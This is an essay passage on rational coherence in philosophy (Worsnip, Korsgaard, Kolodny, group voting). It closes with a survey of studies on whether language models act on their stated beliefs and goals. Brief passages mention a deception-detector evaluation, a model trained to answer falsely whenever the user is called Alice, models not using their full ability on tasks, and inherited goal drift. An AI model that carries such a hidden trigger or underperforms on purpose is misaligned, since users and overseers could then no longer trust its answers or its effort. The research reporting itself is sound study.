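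Worsnip treats cyclical preferences similarly. A philosopher would rather work on an article on Saturday than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can write it in his pyjamas. He would rather volunteer than watch television, because watching television seems callous by comparison. But after a long week he would rather watch television than write. He can keep all three preferences as long as he compares only two options at a time. If he has all three options vividly in mind and still feels no pressure to change anything, Worsnip would say that he has partial desires, not overall preferences.

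On this account, the courier may have a genuine clash at nine o'clock if it hasn't connected its goal with the timetable. If it is fully aware of both and has no tendency to change anything, it merely wishes to deliver by noon. Some philosophers go further and say that nobody can be incoherent in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them "impossibilist" sceptics. They argue that people must be able to break a genuine requirement, so coherence is not a requirement at all. Worsnip avoids this conclusion because people often lack a full view of their own minds, and so can be incoherent.

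Someone might object that Worsnip is making psychological claims without empirical evidence. A dialetheist, a philosopher who thinks that some contradictions are true, may say that she believes both p and not-p and sees no need to change her mind. Worsnip answers that every theory of belief implies that some people misreport their beliefs. That is true, but this reply makes his theory hard to test, since he can reclassify any attitude that seems to be a counterexample. To support the reclassification, he would need other evidence about what the dialetheist believes, such as what she infers and what she would bet on.

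Fink raises a more technical objection in *What (in)coherence is not*. Suppose someone wants to go skiing but has no belief about whether she wants to. Under full transparency she would know that she wants to, so she would no longer lack the belief. The account therefore seems to count this harmless combination as incoherent. Fink concludes that the account would make people incoherent just for having a single attitude. Worsnip could reply that the missing belief comes from the definition of transparency, not from the nature of the desire. That would answer the objection, but he would then have to separate these two sources in every other case as well.

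### Weakness of will and delusion

Weakness of will is a problem for both theories because an agent can be aware of the clash between what she judges she ought to do and what she intends to do. A smoker can sincerely say "I ought to quit, but I'm not going to," and her friends will understand her.

Davidson tried to explain how this is possible without a contradiction in her mind. He distinguished her judgement that, in the light of all her reasons, it would be better to quit from her unconditional judgement that it is better to smoke. She can hold both judgements consistently, much as a juror can think that the evidence points to guilt and still think the man innocent. The smoker breaks the principle that people should follow their judgement about all their reasons, but an interpreter can still make sense of her. A drawback of this explanation is that it rules out knowingly acting against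 an unconditional judgement, which some smokers would say they do.

Worsnip considers two simpler replies. One is that she doesn't really think she ought to quit, and means only that other people would say so. The other is that her attitudes aren't incoherent. He thinks both go too far and suggests that incoherence comes in degrees. It is very hard to understand someone who says there is conclusive evidence that giving to charity saves lives, but that it doesn't save lives. It is easier to understand someone who says he ought to give away most of his earnings but isn't going to. Worsnip concludes that people have a weaker tendency to bring their intentions into line with their judgements about what they ought to do, and that something else can sometimes block this tendency. Fink takes the same cases to show that incoherence doesn't require this kind of tendency.

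Worsnip's suggestion fits the smoker well, but it weakens the link between coherence and agency. It implies that a person can see that two of her attitudes clash and still genuinely have both. The only link left is that someone with no tendency at all to do what she "ought" would not be making judgements about what she ought to do. The smoker is also coherent in most other ways. She takes enough money to the shop, asks for the brand she likes and remembers where she left her lighter.

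Lisa Bortolotti, a philosopher of psychology, argues in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that people can have beliefs without meeting the standards of rationality that interpretationists set. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. They maintain this despite the evidence, and many make no effort to find the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that such a delusion can't be a belief. Bortolotti replies that many ordinary beliefs have the same faults. People keep their prejudices after seeing them refuted, and profess principles that they don't act on. If irrationality disqualified the delusion, it would disqualify these beliefs too. Attributing the belief to a patient also explains why he is suspicious of his wife.

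A follower of Davidson can reply that the patient must have many sensible beliefs about his wife, such as what she looks like and where she lives, or the delusion would not be about her. Bortolotti can accept this, because it doesn't require the delusion itself to be rational. Her examples make it implausible that any particular belief must cohere with the rest, but they don't show that a mind could be incoherent throughout. Nobody has said how much coherence is enough, and there may be no exact amount.

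### A board that votes

Groups make a useful test because we can see how their attitudes arise. Suppose that three directors run the courier's company and vote on three propositions:

- p: the island ferry will stop running this winter.
- If p then q: if the ferry stops, the company needs its own boat.
- q: the company needs its own boat.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
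| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. Emil expects the ferry to stop but thinks the company could manage by hiring boats. Farah thinks the company would need a boat if the ferry stopped, but expects the ferry to keep running. Yet by majority vote, the company accepts p, accepts "if p then q", and rejects q. This can happen because different majorities accept the two premises. Only Dana belongs to both, so only Dana accepts q.

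Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They showed that, for connected propositions like these, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works whatever consistent views the members hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each proposition in the same way, looking only at the members' votes on that proposition.

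A group can avoid this inconsistency by giving up completeness and requiring more than two thirds of the votes to accept or reject anything. If each member's views on these three propositions are consistent, the group's will be too. Suppose more than two thirds accepted p, more than two thirds accepted "if p then q", and more than two thirds rejected q. Fewer than one third would dissent from each view, so the dissenters would add up to less than the whole group. At least one member would then hold all three views and be inconsistent. But with three directors, this rule requires unanimity. Dana, Emil and Farah disagree about each proposition, so their company would have no view on whether it needs a boat.

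List and Pettit recommend giving up the last condition instead. The board could vote on p and on "if p then q", and accept whatever follows. The company would conclude that it needs a boat, although two of the three directors think it doesn't. If the board instead gave priority to the vote on q and the vote on either p or "if p then q", it would have to reject the remaining proposition, which two directors accept. So every complete and consistent result overrules a majority on something. The directors could also take a straw vote, notice the clash and discuss which view the company should change.

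In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that a group must sometimes overrule the majority of its members to be an agent. Agents have to act on their views, and others have to be able to hold them to what they say. A company that followed the majority on every question would warn its customers that the ferry was stopping, tell its bank that it would then need a boat, and refuse to buy or hire one on the grounds that it didn't need one. Its view on whether it needed a boat would also have no connection with its reasons.

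A single inconsistent vote would hardly end the company's agency, just as one missing intention doesn't end the courier's. It matters more whether anything in the company would respond to the inconsistency. If a secretary merely records each majority, nothing would, and Worsnip's account suggests that the minutes contain tallies of votes, not beliefs of the company. If the board has a regular way to find and remove inconsistencies, the company does have something like the disposition he describes. This suggests that agency depends more on being able to restore coherence than on being coherent at every moment. But that ability doesn't determine which view to give up, so whoever decides the order of the votes could decide whether the company gets a boat.

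### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Christine Korsgaard makes the stronger claim that acting commits an agent to the principles of rationality. If she is right, agents can't treat these principles as optional. In *The Activity of Reason*, she distinguishes reason as the active capacity of the mind from reason as a set of principles, such as the rules of logic and of practical reasoning. She connects the two by holding that for a mind to be active is for it to follow such principles. Philosophers call this kind of theory constitutivism because it derives norms from what constitutes action or agency.

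Korsgaard compares action to building a house. A house is supposed to give shelter, so a leaking roof is a fault by the house's own standards, and a builder can't reasonably ask why leaks matter. On her view, to act is to make oneself the cause of some end, so an agent that sets out to deliver a parcel by noon is committed to taking the steps this requires. The agent as a whole must also be the cause, rather than just an impulse within it. Korsgaard thinks this second condition requires acting on principles that one could will as universal laws, which is Kant's basic principle of morality. *How We Can Be Free* similarly argues that conforming to both the means-end principle and Kant's moral principle is part of what action is. Many critics doubt that so much morality can be derived from the idea of action, but one could accept the claim about means and ends without the claim about morality.

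One objection is that this would make irrational action impossible. If agents must conform to the principles in order to act, someone who violates them seems not to be acting at all. Korsgaard replies that action involves trying to conform, and that people can try and fail, just as a builder can build a bad house. The courier at nine o'clock is then still an agent, though a defective one.

David Enoch objected in 2006 that none of this gives anyone a reason to care. He imagines a critic who replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", meaning something very like an agent but without the aim that Korsgaard says agents must have. Enoch compares agency to chess, in which players must try to checkmate their opponents but have a reason to do so only if they have a reason to play. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) explains the comparison with the example of a building about to collapse,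 where the best chess move has no bearing on what the player should do. Enoch argues that the norms of agency likewise give people reasons only if they have a separate reason to be agents.

Constitutivists usually answer that one cannot opt out of agency as one can opt out of chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two reasons. Agency has a wider scope than any other activity, because playing chess, giving up chess and wondering whether to play are all exercises of it. Agency also continues while one questions it, because weighing reasons is something agents do, whereas a chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worthwhile. So if the shmagent is really asking for a reason, he is already an agent. Ferrero adds that even someone who decides to commit suicide must use agency to weigh the decision and find the means.

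Silverstein defends constitutivism too, but thinks that this answer uses the wrong word, because agency is easy to escape by falling asleep or taking a pill. He argues that having to act in order to leave agency deliberately doesn't trap people in it, just as having to do something in his office in order to leave doesn't trap him there. Silverstein separates two versions of Enoch's question. In the first, an agent asks whether to remain one. People ask this everyday question when they consider taking a nap or having a general anaesthetic, and a soldier may ask it when considering whether to jump on a grenade to save his comrades. The norms of agency can settle such questions, sometimes in favour of ceasing to be an agent. In the second version, the question comes from a being that isn't an agent and doesn't engage in practical reasoning. Silverstein argues that it makes no sense to ask what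 reasons for action there are from that point of view.

Enoch maintains in *Shmagency Revisited* that norms built into agency may still be as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they have no further reason to be agents. Ferrero's point shows that the shmagent can't win the argument by taking part in it, but being unable to argue against a norm without relying on it doesn't show that the norm is justified. Silverstein gives the example of someone falling from a great height who can't stop. Asking whether this person should be falling is pointless, but that doesn't give falling any authority.

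The outcome of this dispute may not matter for most questions about coherence. The smoker and the Capgras patient are still agents, not shmagents, even though they fail to meet particular requirements of coherence. Even if agency can't be optional for anyone who deliberates, we would need a separate argument to show that each requirement of coherence is part of agency.

### Whether there is reason to be coherent

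The courier could therefore admit that its attitudes clash and still ask why it should resolve the clash. Niko Kolodny raised this challenge in his 2005 article *Why Be Rational?* The question makes little sense if "rational" means responding correctly to reasons, since nobody needs a further reason to do what they have reason to do. But coherence requirements concern how attitudes fit together, so it's fair to ask what reason anyone has to satisfy them.

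If everyone had reason to be coherent, wicked intentions could produce reasons to carry them out. Jo, who intends to kill Jay as violently as possible, would seem to have a reason to use a cleaver. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. It could also arise with beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome pointed out that every proposition entails itself, so if having a belief were a reason to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would support itself.

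The wide-scope requirement seems to avoid this, because Jo can satisfy it by giving up the murder. Joseph Raz argued that the problem returns. He held that people with a reason to achieve something have some reason to do anything that would help to achieve it. Choosing the cleaver would make Jo coherent, so Jo would have some reason to choose it. Broome and others reject this principle, at least in its general form. It does seem too broad, because someone with good reason to get rid of a headache doesn't obviously have even a slight reason to be beheaded.

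Bratman proposes that the reason to be coherent comes from self-governance. People govern their own lives when their actions come from where they stand. If a woman intends an end but not the means she knows to be necessary, she has no clear stand on that end, so she isn't governing herself in that part of her life. If she has reason to govern herself, she has reason to resolve the incoherence. This explains why a planner should care about coherence even when no money or time is at stake.

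People who can't give up an attitude are a problem here, as they were for wide scope. If Jo were unable to abandon the murder, self-governance would seem to support choosing the cleaver. Bratman replies that the reason doesn't apply when people can't change their attitudes. But then Jo would be incoherent without having a reason to become coherent, so not every case of incoherence would go against a reason. It is also doubtful that everyone has reason to govern themselves in everything they do, since governing himself well makes a murderer more dangerous.

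Some philosophers instead say that people should be coherent so that others can interpret them, or because coherence helps them do what is worth doing. These philosophers also have to show that coherence always serves the goal and that everyone always has a reason to pursue that goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no existing proposal has clearly succeeded on both points.

*Vindicating the normativity of rationality* argues that the demand for such a reason is a mistake. H. A. Prichard had said much the same about morality. If someone asks why they should keep a promise, it may be a mistake to look for an answer beyond the promise itself. Perhaps people should likewise avoid incoherence for its own sake. But it is much less obvious that people should care whether their attitudes fit together than that they should keep promises. Kolodny thinks that valuing coherence for its own sake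 would be a kind of fetish. He also points out that people seldom consider coherence when they reason. The courier looks at a timetable to decide what to believe about ferries, and doesn't ask which belief would best match its other attitudes.

Kolodny concludes that coherence as such has no authority. He argues that it seems to have authority because people who believe they have conclusive reason to do something feel that they must do it. The smoker feels pressure to quit because she believes she has conclusive reason to, but if that belief is false, the pressure doesn't correspond to any reason. This explanation works well for the smoker but less well for the courier, which has no opinion about what it has reason to do. It also doesn't explain why people criticise someone else for being incoherent, since the critics need not share that person's beliefs about reasons.

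*Coherence as Competence* explains the criticism better. It argues that many incoherent attitudes reveal bad dispositions, which would lead the person to go wrong about real reasons in other cases. On this view, the courier's clash is like a driver's failure to look in the mirror on an empty road, which does no harm there, but someone who drives like that will probably cause an accident elsewhere. Coherence therefore matters but has no authority of its own, and an isolated clash that came from no bad disposition would not be a fault of this kind.

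Those who think that people always have reason to be coherent must accept either that Jo has a slight reason to choose the cleaver, or that a reason to achieve something doesn't always extend to the ways of achieving it. They must also say what the reason to be coherent is, or accept that it has no further explanation. Those who deny that coherence has any authority must accept that a person can be irrational without going against any reason, and explain why anyone should mind being called irrational. Worsnip gives Victorian etiquette, Mafia morality and French grammar in 1931 as examples of requirements that can exist without reasons to obey them. Coherence doesn't seem to depend on convention as those requirements do, but he suggests that facts about what it is to have beliefs and intentions could take the place of convention. He leaves open whether anyone has reason to be coherent.

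Philosophers who explain incoherence entirely as a failure to respond to reasons avoid both sets of problems, but they still have trouble explaining cases like the hospital patient's crossword, in which every attitude is permissible on its own.

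## Whether language models act coherently with their beliefs and goals

If a system must have largely coherent attitudes to have beliefs and desires at all, then whether a language model has them depends partly on its behavior, which researchers can measure. Language models are a hard case because a model may state one probability and act on another. It is also often unclear what a model wants, or whether it wants anything.

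### Two unknowns

If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can make a good guess at the third. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that we usually know what animals desire. We know that a dog wants food, for example, so we can infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires may be unknown. Suppose the model runs the courier's program and stays on the quay while the 10:15 ferry leaves. This behaviour fits a model that wants to deliver the parcel but believes the ferry is cancelled, and it also fits one that knows the ferry is leaving but doesn't care about the parcel.

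Experiments can separate such descriptions, but the results are harder to interpret for language models. If an experimenter tells the model that the harbour has closed, the model may change its belief, or it may treat the sentence as a prompt to role-play. In a pure conversation, the model also only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, it does nothing else that could show which statement it believes. If a man says the ferry is cancelled and then runs to catch it, his running shows that he doesn't believe what he said. Smith and colleagues therefore expect better evidence from models that can act, for example by running software.

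Even a consistent pattern of false statements doesn't have to come from a belief. If developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, the model has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

### Goals and memories in files

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some systems built around language models have beliefs and desires on most leading theories. Its main example is the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent has a file that records its goals and what it has observed. A language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their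 replies into its plan.

If beliefs and desires are dispositions to act, this agent seems to have them, because it acted in ways that would tend to bring about a successful party if its memories were accurate. Interpretationists can reach the same conclusion, since little would unify the agent's many conversations without the goal of a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent also meets the stricter requirement that beliefs and desires involve stored representations, because its memories are English sentences and affect what it does next.

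Other theories set requirements that a language model may not meet. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up belief, so on his view an agent without consciousness is at best a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent that feels nothing has no desires. Other philosophers define belief by the role it plays in a scientific theory of human cognition, and a language model may be too unlike a human brain to have beliefs in that sense.

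The argument also assumes that the sentences in the file work as their labels suggest. Like a written plan, a line that begins "You desire" may have little effect on what the model does, and finding out requires experiments.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They ask the model for the probability that a patient has some condition and, in a separate conversation, ask it to make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the diagnosis, the decision should not help predict any further whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model gives each of 200 patients a 30 per cent probability of having the condition and recommends treating half of them. If the treated half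 turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model had information about the diagnosis that its stated probability left out.

A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also require decisions to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Their only assumption about the model's preferences is that they depend solely on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, any behaviour would pass, for much the same reason Shah gave. In four medical settings, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, but only a small amount for the strongest models.

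Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, don't treat any single answer as the model's belief. They suppose that a hidden degree of belief, z, lies behind all its answers and that each answer reflects z imperfectly. They then ask whether an observer who infers z from some of the answers can predict the others. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease;
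- whether a given player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, based on transcripts of games between language models;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

For each case, the model gave 16 answers. One was a numerical probability, two were coarser judgements of likelihood, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these decisions presented the same four choices in three ways. One version told the model to say yes if the probability was above a stated threshold. Another offered a bet that gains r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability of illness, this bet is worth taking when

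p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1)

so a gain of four points corresponds to a threshold of 20 per cent. The third version said that missing a sick patient was r times as bad as screening a healthy one, which implies the same threshold.

For each yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder use the formula

log[P_j / (1 − P_j)] = α_j + β_j × log[z / (1 − z)]

where P_j is the chance that the model says yes and β_j is positive. Together, α_j and β_j fix the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, and β_j determines how sharply the answers change around it. If that value is 0.2 and β_j is 2, the model says yes about 17 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, and about 75 per cent of the time when z is 0.3. The numerical probability varies around z itself, which ties z to the ordinary scale of probability. The formula can't fit just any behaviour, because one number per case has to account for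 all 16 answers, and a higher z must always make a yes more likely.

They fitted the formula separately to nine language models and tested it on cases they had held back. They inferred z from the three judgements of likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. A single degree of belief was enough, since adding a second hidden number or a more flexible curve barely improved the predictions.

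They also used the formula to predict answers for a pairing of question version and domain that it had not been fitted to. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but got much worse for weaker ones. For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power that the other answers gave together. Asking a strong model how likely something is therefore seems to be a good way to measure its belief, at least for questions like these.

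Comparing the three versions of each choice also shows whether wording matters. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, switched from no to yes close to the thresholds in its instructions. Qwen3 32B switched further from them, and the small Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk when it was described differently. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since someone who dislikes risk might do the same. They suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief, but that these don't work as exact probabilities. A model could treat one outcome as more likely than another without giving either an exact probability.

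These experiments test whether a belief helps to predict behaviour. A simple calculator that scored patients by age and blood pressure could also give 16 consistent answers from a single number. A language model does something harder, because it follows instructions in ordinary language and works on unrelated subjects, but a realist could still deny that it believes anything. Every prompt also asked the model to reason before answering, so it may have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold. Because most of the decisions came with a rule or a set of payoffs, only the model's beliefs had to be inferred, and the experiments show little about what a model wants when nobody gives it a goal.

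### The model and the conversation

Two copies of a model can read about the same patient and reason their way to different conclusions, so it is unclear whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder studied this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases in each domain. They had each model reason about each case five separate times without requiring a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning.

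Roughly half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed, and the rest appeared among answers that followed the same reasoning. The reasoning would have made no difference if the belief belonged entirely to the trained model, whereas the five answers after each piece of reasoning would have been identical if the reasoning settled the belief completely.

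In a related experiment, answers from one conversation helped to predict decisions in another conversation about the same case, but usually predicted decisions in their own conversation better. So training gives the copies similar beliefs, which each conversation can change. To predict what the courier's program will do next, an observer would do better to ask it in the conversation where it is making the delivery, because a fresh copy may have a different view.

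### Preferences that form cycles

Models with fairly coherent beliefs may still have incoherent preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to choose between pairs of items. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

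A model with one fixed ranking might produce such a cycle if its answers were noisy. But under the usual theories of noisy choice, a model that picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. All seven models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order of the options fixed. The models broke it in moral comparisons and in factual ones, such as which of two cities is larger.

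Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings, each internally consistent. The answers can then be inconsistent overall, just as the three directors of the courier's company each held consistent views but produced an inconsistent majority. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one, though the number needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for judging jokes. The mixture describes a model's answers as if they came from separate rankings, but doesn't show that the model contains them. There could be other explanations, such as the model comparing different pairs on different features.

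Two other papers also found inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking of principles. The best model, GPT-5.2, had 10 of its 12 sets fit such a ranking. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues had six models estimate a person's preferences in numbers, such as how much the person would pay for an item. No single utility function fitted the answers. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so the inconsistency is in what the models seem to believe rather than in their own desires.

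### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a consistent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as two government policies, or saving lives in one country or another. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted, on average, 94 per cent of the choices that weren't used to build it. This is compatible with the evidence of cycles, because the choices a ranking fails to predict can still form a pattern. The two studies also mostly used different models.

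Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to make an effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they could have done better.

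A person who wanted an outcome would probably work harder to bring it about. The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or their preferences may have been too weak to matter. But they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore the prize. Their choices between two outcomes were a poor guide to what would motivate them, and it would be risky to call such choices desires without further evidence.

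### How much of its ability a model uses

If urging a model to try harder improves its work, it wasn't using its full ability before. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a measure:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A model scores 1 for goal-directedness if it does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance. For example, suppose random choices produce towers with an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. The score measures how fully a model uses its abilities, so a model with weak abilities can still score 1.

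In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulated agent's score was the score the model could have reached.

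In a second task, models had to work out how to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers despite random errors and irrelevant text. The last task combined all these demands.

Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it improved but still fell well short of what it could do.

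The measure assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks and understands how they fit together in the large one. It also accounts only for the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and taking few measurements might serve that goal well.

All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores aren't a guide to systems of late 2026. Zhou and Ackerman's newer effort experiment suggests that models still don't use all their ability by default. It can't directly replace the earlier scores, because it compares essays and reports with each other and doesn't estimate the best work each model could have done.

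### Keeping to a goal

A planning agent also has to keep its goal throughout a long task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gradually moved money into the wrong stocks. The newer models, all from 2025, kept almost perfectly to their assigned goal for 30 steps.

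The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its original goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another version, the models were instructed to reduce emissions first and switch to profit later. In the longest trials, most models recognised after taking over that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the old stocks, although they were instructed to use the whole budget.

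This looks like a failure of means-end coherence, since these models identified the end and left out a step it required. Uncertainty about what the instructions meant may be part of the cause, since a clearer prompt reduced the drift in some models, most of all in GPT-5-mini. A model might also reasonably treat a fund's history as evidence of what its owner wants. The results show that stability alone isn't enough for good planning, because a model can be stable by continuing its predecessor's mistake.

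*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that varies between attempts, rather than a mismatch between its actions and its beliefs or goals. It compared at least 30 attempts at each question and found that this share rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. A model that made the same error every time would count as coherent by this measure, even if it always said that it intended to do otherwise.

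### Beliefs and plans inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs in the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The model could see a whole grid as text and moved through it towards a goal square. In every run where a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal. It also picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs without a door, where the key had no use.

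Arghal and colleagues studied how the model represented the grid by training a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probe identified about 75 per cent of squares correctly. On this decoded map, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available. About 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some failures may therefore come from mistaken beliefs rather than a lack of purpose.

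However, the real grid explained the moves slightly better than the decoded one, and about 87 per cent of moves were the best available on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe loses information by choosing a single position each for the model and the goal. Allowing several possible positions improved the match, but also made it easier for a move to count as right.

Another probe used the model's activity to predict its next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about a plan, though not much beyond the next few steps.

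Information that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does, so experimenters have to change the information to find out. Arghal and colleagues edited the model's internal activity as if the model or the goal were somewhere else, but the model's moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

A follow-up by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measures how well each move fits the decoded belief. It uses

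gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

where both averages are over the positions that the probe considers possible, and the values come from the model's own past choices. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, although the probe became worse at locating the model. Reasoning seems to have brought moves into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, so the exact size of the gap means little. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

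Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect than editing the internal activity. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model usually favoured the move that went with the new reasoning. Edits to its internal activity that aimed at a particular move succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than random edits. The evidence that the written reasoning guides action is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the internal information does, though the model may still use that information, since other edits might work.

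The model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning and kept to it until it acted. This only partly resembles forming an intention. When Okcu and colleagues added one sentence saying that the second-best move was correct, the model switched to that move in 62.5 per cent of cases, even when it had given its original move a probability of at least 95 per cent. Bratman's planners reconsider when they learn something that matters, but the added sentence contained no new information about the grid.
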